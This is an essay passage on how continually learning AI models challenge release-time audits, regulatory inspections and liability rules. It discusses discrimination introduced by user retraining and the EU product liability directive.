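
### Rules at release or regular inspections

Wilf-Townsend, who teaches law at Georgetown University, argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025) that models that learn from each user would undermine most current approaches to regulation. The rules for models in laws such as the AI Act and SB 53 use training compute to identify which models need attention. If a model can gain abilities from how one person uses it, its training compute at release becomes a worse guide to what it can do. An audit at release also can't show what the model will have learned after a year in a pharmaceutical company's laboratory.

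Some experts prefer rules that govern how a company develops models and manages risk, instead of rules that set requirements for each model. Wilf-Townsend thinks these rules are also weaker for models that learn from users, because important changes would happen after the developer had finished its work. At present, AI laboratories understand their models best and decide what the models become. Personal training gives some of that control to users, who usually cannot test a model and may not know that it has changed.

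The first argument is right about audits but less convincing about the number of models. Wilf-Townsend expects at least as many models as users, which "could be the nail in the coffin" for rules aimed at models. The Commission's guidelines avoid this problem by treating everything the provider trains as one model. The provider stays responsible for all of it, but this doesn't help anyone find out what a particular user's copy can do.

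The argument about companies depends on where the training happens. A provider that hosts the adapters chooses the update rule, runs the training and can refuse an update, so a rule about company conduct can cover all three. If people train open models on their own computers, the company controls much less. Wilf-Townsend also raises the question of hosting, and suggests that regulators might examine individual copies or restrict how developers let models change. Examining copies could mean continuously monitoring people's private assistants, which he recognises as a serious privacy problem.

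In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel objects to checks at release for a related reason. If a base model changes every day because of millions of work sessions, the moment between training and deployment is no longer special. If the government evaluates providers at all, Patel would prefer monthly or quarterly risk inspections. He also thinks it unwise to settle on a safety regime now, since nobody knows what the technology will look like in a year, let alone ten.

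Regular inspections make sense for models that keep changing, but they can't replace the provider's own checks, because a model that trains every night gets about 30 updates between monthly inspections and about 90 between quarterly ones. They can't replace a check at release either. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy them, and an inspector who finds a problem three months later can't recall the copies. Even with a hosted model, a fault in the base model reaches every user on the first day.

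Testing what all users share also costs least at release. Hacker and Holweg argue on economic grounds for placing duties on the original developer, which can deal with a risk more cheaply than a thousand companies that build on its model, and usually knows more about it. Their argument applies to the base model and the update rule, which the provider can test before anyone has a personal copy, but not to what a user later teaches their assistant.

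The EU already combines the two approaches by requiring providers of models with systemic risk to assess them before key decisions and at regular intervals afterwards. Patel's warning about fixing rules too early applies more to numbers such as the one-third threshold, which suits a company that retrains a whole model much better than one that trains a million adapters. The Commission can change that number without a new law because it appears only in guidelines, which the Commission has promised to review as the technology develops. A threshold in a statute, such as the one in SB 53, is harder to change.

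### The insurance agent

Wilf-Townsend gives an example of how hard it could be to decide who is liable. A developer takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race. A software company retrains the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent then uses the tool for some time and unintentionally changes it so that it discriminates illegally against clients. The agent caused the change but probably couldn't have noticed it. The developer knows most about such risks but didn't cause this one. The software company chose to bring the model into a business where discrimination is a known danger.

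Hacker and Holweg discuss a similar case, a chatbot that decides who can get car insurance. To determine who is responsible for discrimination, they propose running the same cases through the original model and the modified one. If the original discriminates too, its provider is responsible. If only the modified model does, whoever modified it is at fault. If the modification made an existing fault worse, both may be liable.

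In the insurance agent's case, the test needs three models. Suppose an investigator prepares 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for a name that suggests the applicant's ethnicity. The developer's base model treats the two applications differently in 4 pairs, the software company's version in 5 and the agent's version in 60. The increase from 5 to 60 happened while the agent was using the tool.

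That doesn't yet make the agent responsible. The agent only accepted and corrected suggestions, and the software company decided to let those corrections change the weights. To find out whether the update rule or the agent's corrections caused the discrimination, the investigator could test the models of 200 other agents. If 80 of those models have also begun to discriminate, the update rule is probably at fault, because ordinary use leads to the problem. If none has, the cause is more likely something unusual in this agent's corrections. Even then, the company may have been careless not to check updates for discrimination.

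The comparison can also understate the developer's responsibility, because a base model may pass the test and still be unusually easy to spoil. Hacker and Holweg accept that a provider can be liable for failing to guard against foreseeable changes or to warn about known weaknesses. Otherwise, they would hold each company to the precautions that are possible and reasonable given its control over the system.

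None of this works if the original model no longer exists. Hacker and Holweg therefore want a voluntary repository where providers can deposit unmodified versions. If a provider hadn't deposited its model, courts would presume the fault was in the original until the provider showed otherwise. This would need a new law. For personal models, the deposit would have to include the update rule, and somebody would need to keep the user's earlier checkpoints.

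### When an assistant learns something dangerous

The EU's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover the insurance case, because discrimination isn't among the kinds of damage it lists.

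Suppose a hosted assistant learns the wrong dose for a medicine from a confused conversation, and its user falls ill after following its advice. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. The provider couldn't use that defence if the defect came from software still within its control. The directive defines control broadly enough to include the ability to supply updates, so the provider could also lose the defence for an assistant on the user's phone. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective.

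The user would still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the illness. If technical complexity makes either point excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once the user has shown that it is likely. The court can also order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the log of what the assistant learned each night. If the provider fails to disclose that evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective.

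A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others becomes liable as a manufacturer. It can escape liability if the defect lies in a part that its change didn't affect. That defence will often be hard to prove for an adapter, because the adapter is used in every calculation.

According to DataGuidance, if continuous learning substantially modifies a product, the law treats the modified product as newly supplied at that moment. Hacker and Holweg add that this restarts the period after which claims expire, normally ten years. A provider would then want to know which nightly update was substantial, but in a month of small changes there may be no single update that qualifies.

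Someone who trains an open model at home with their own script would have a weaker claim against the model's developer. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A commercial developer could argue that the defect arose later and outside its control, although a court might have to decide whether an open licence counts as consent to the change. The court could also reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the harm.
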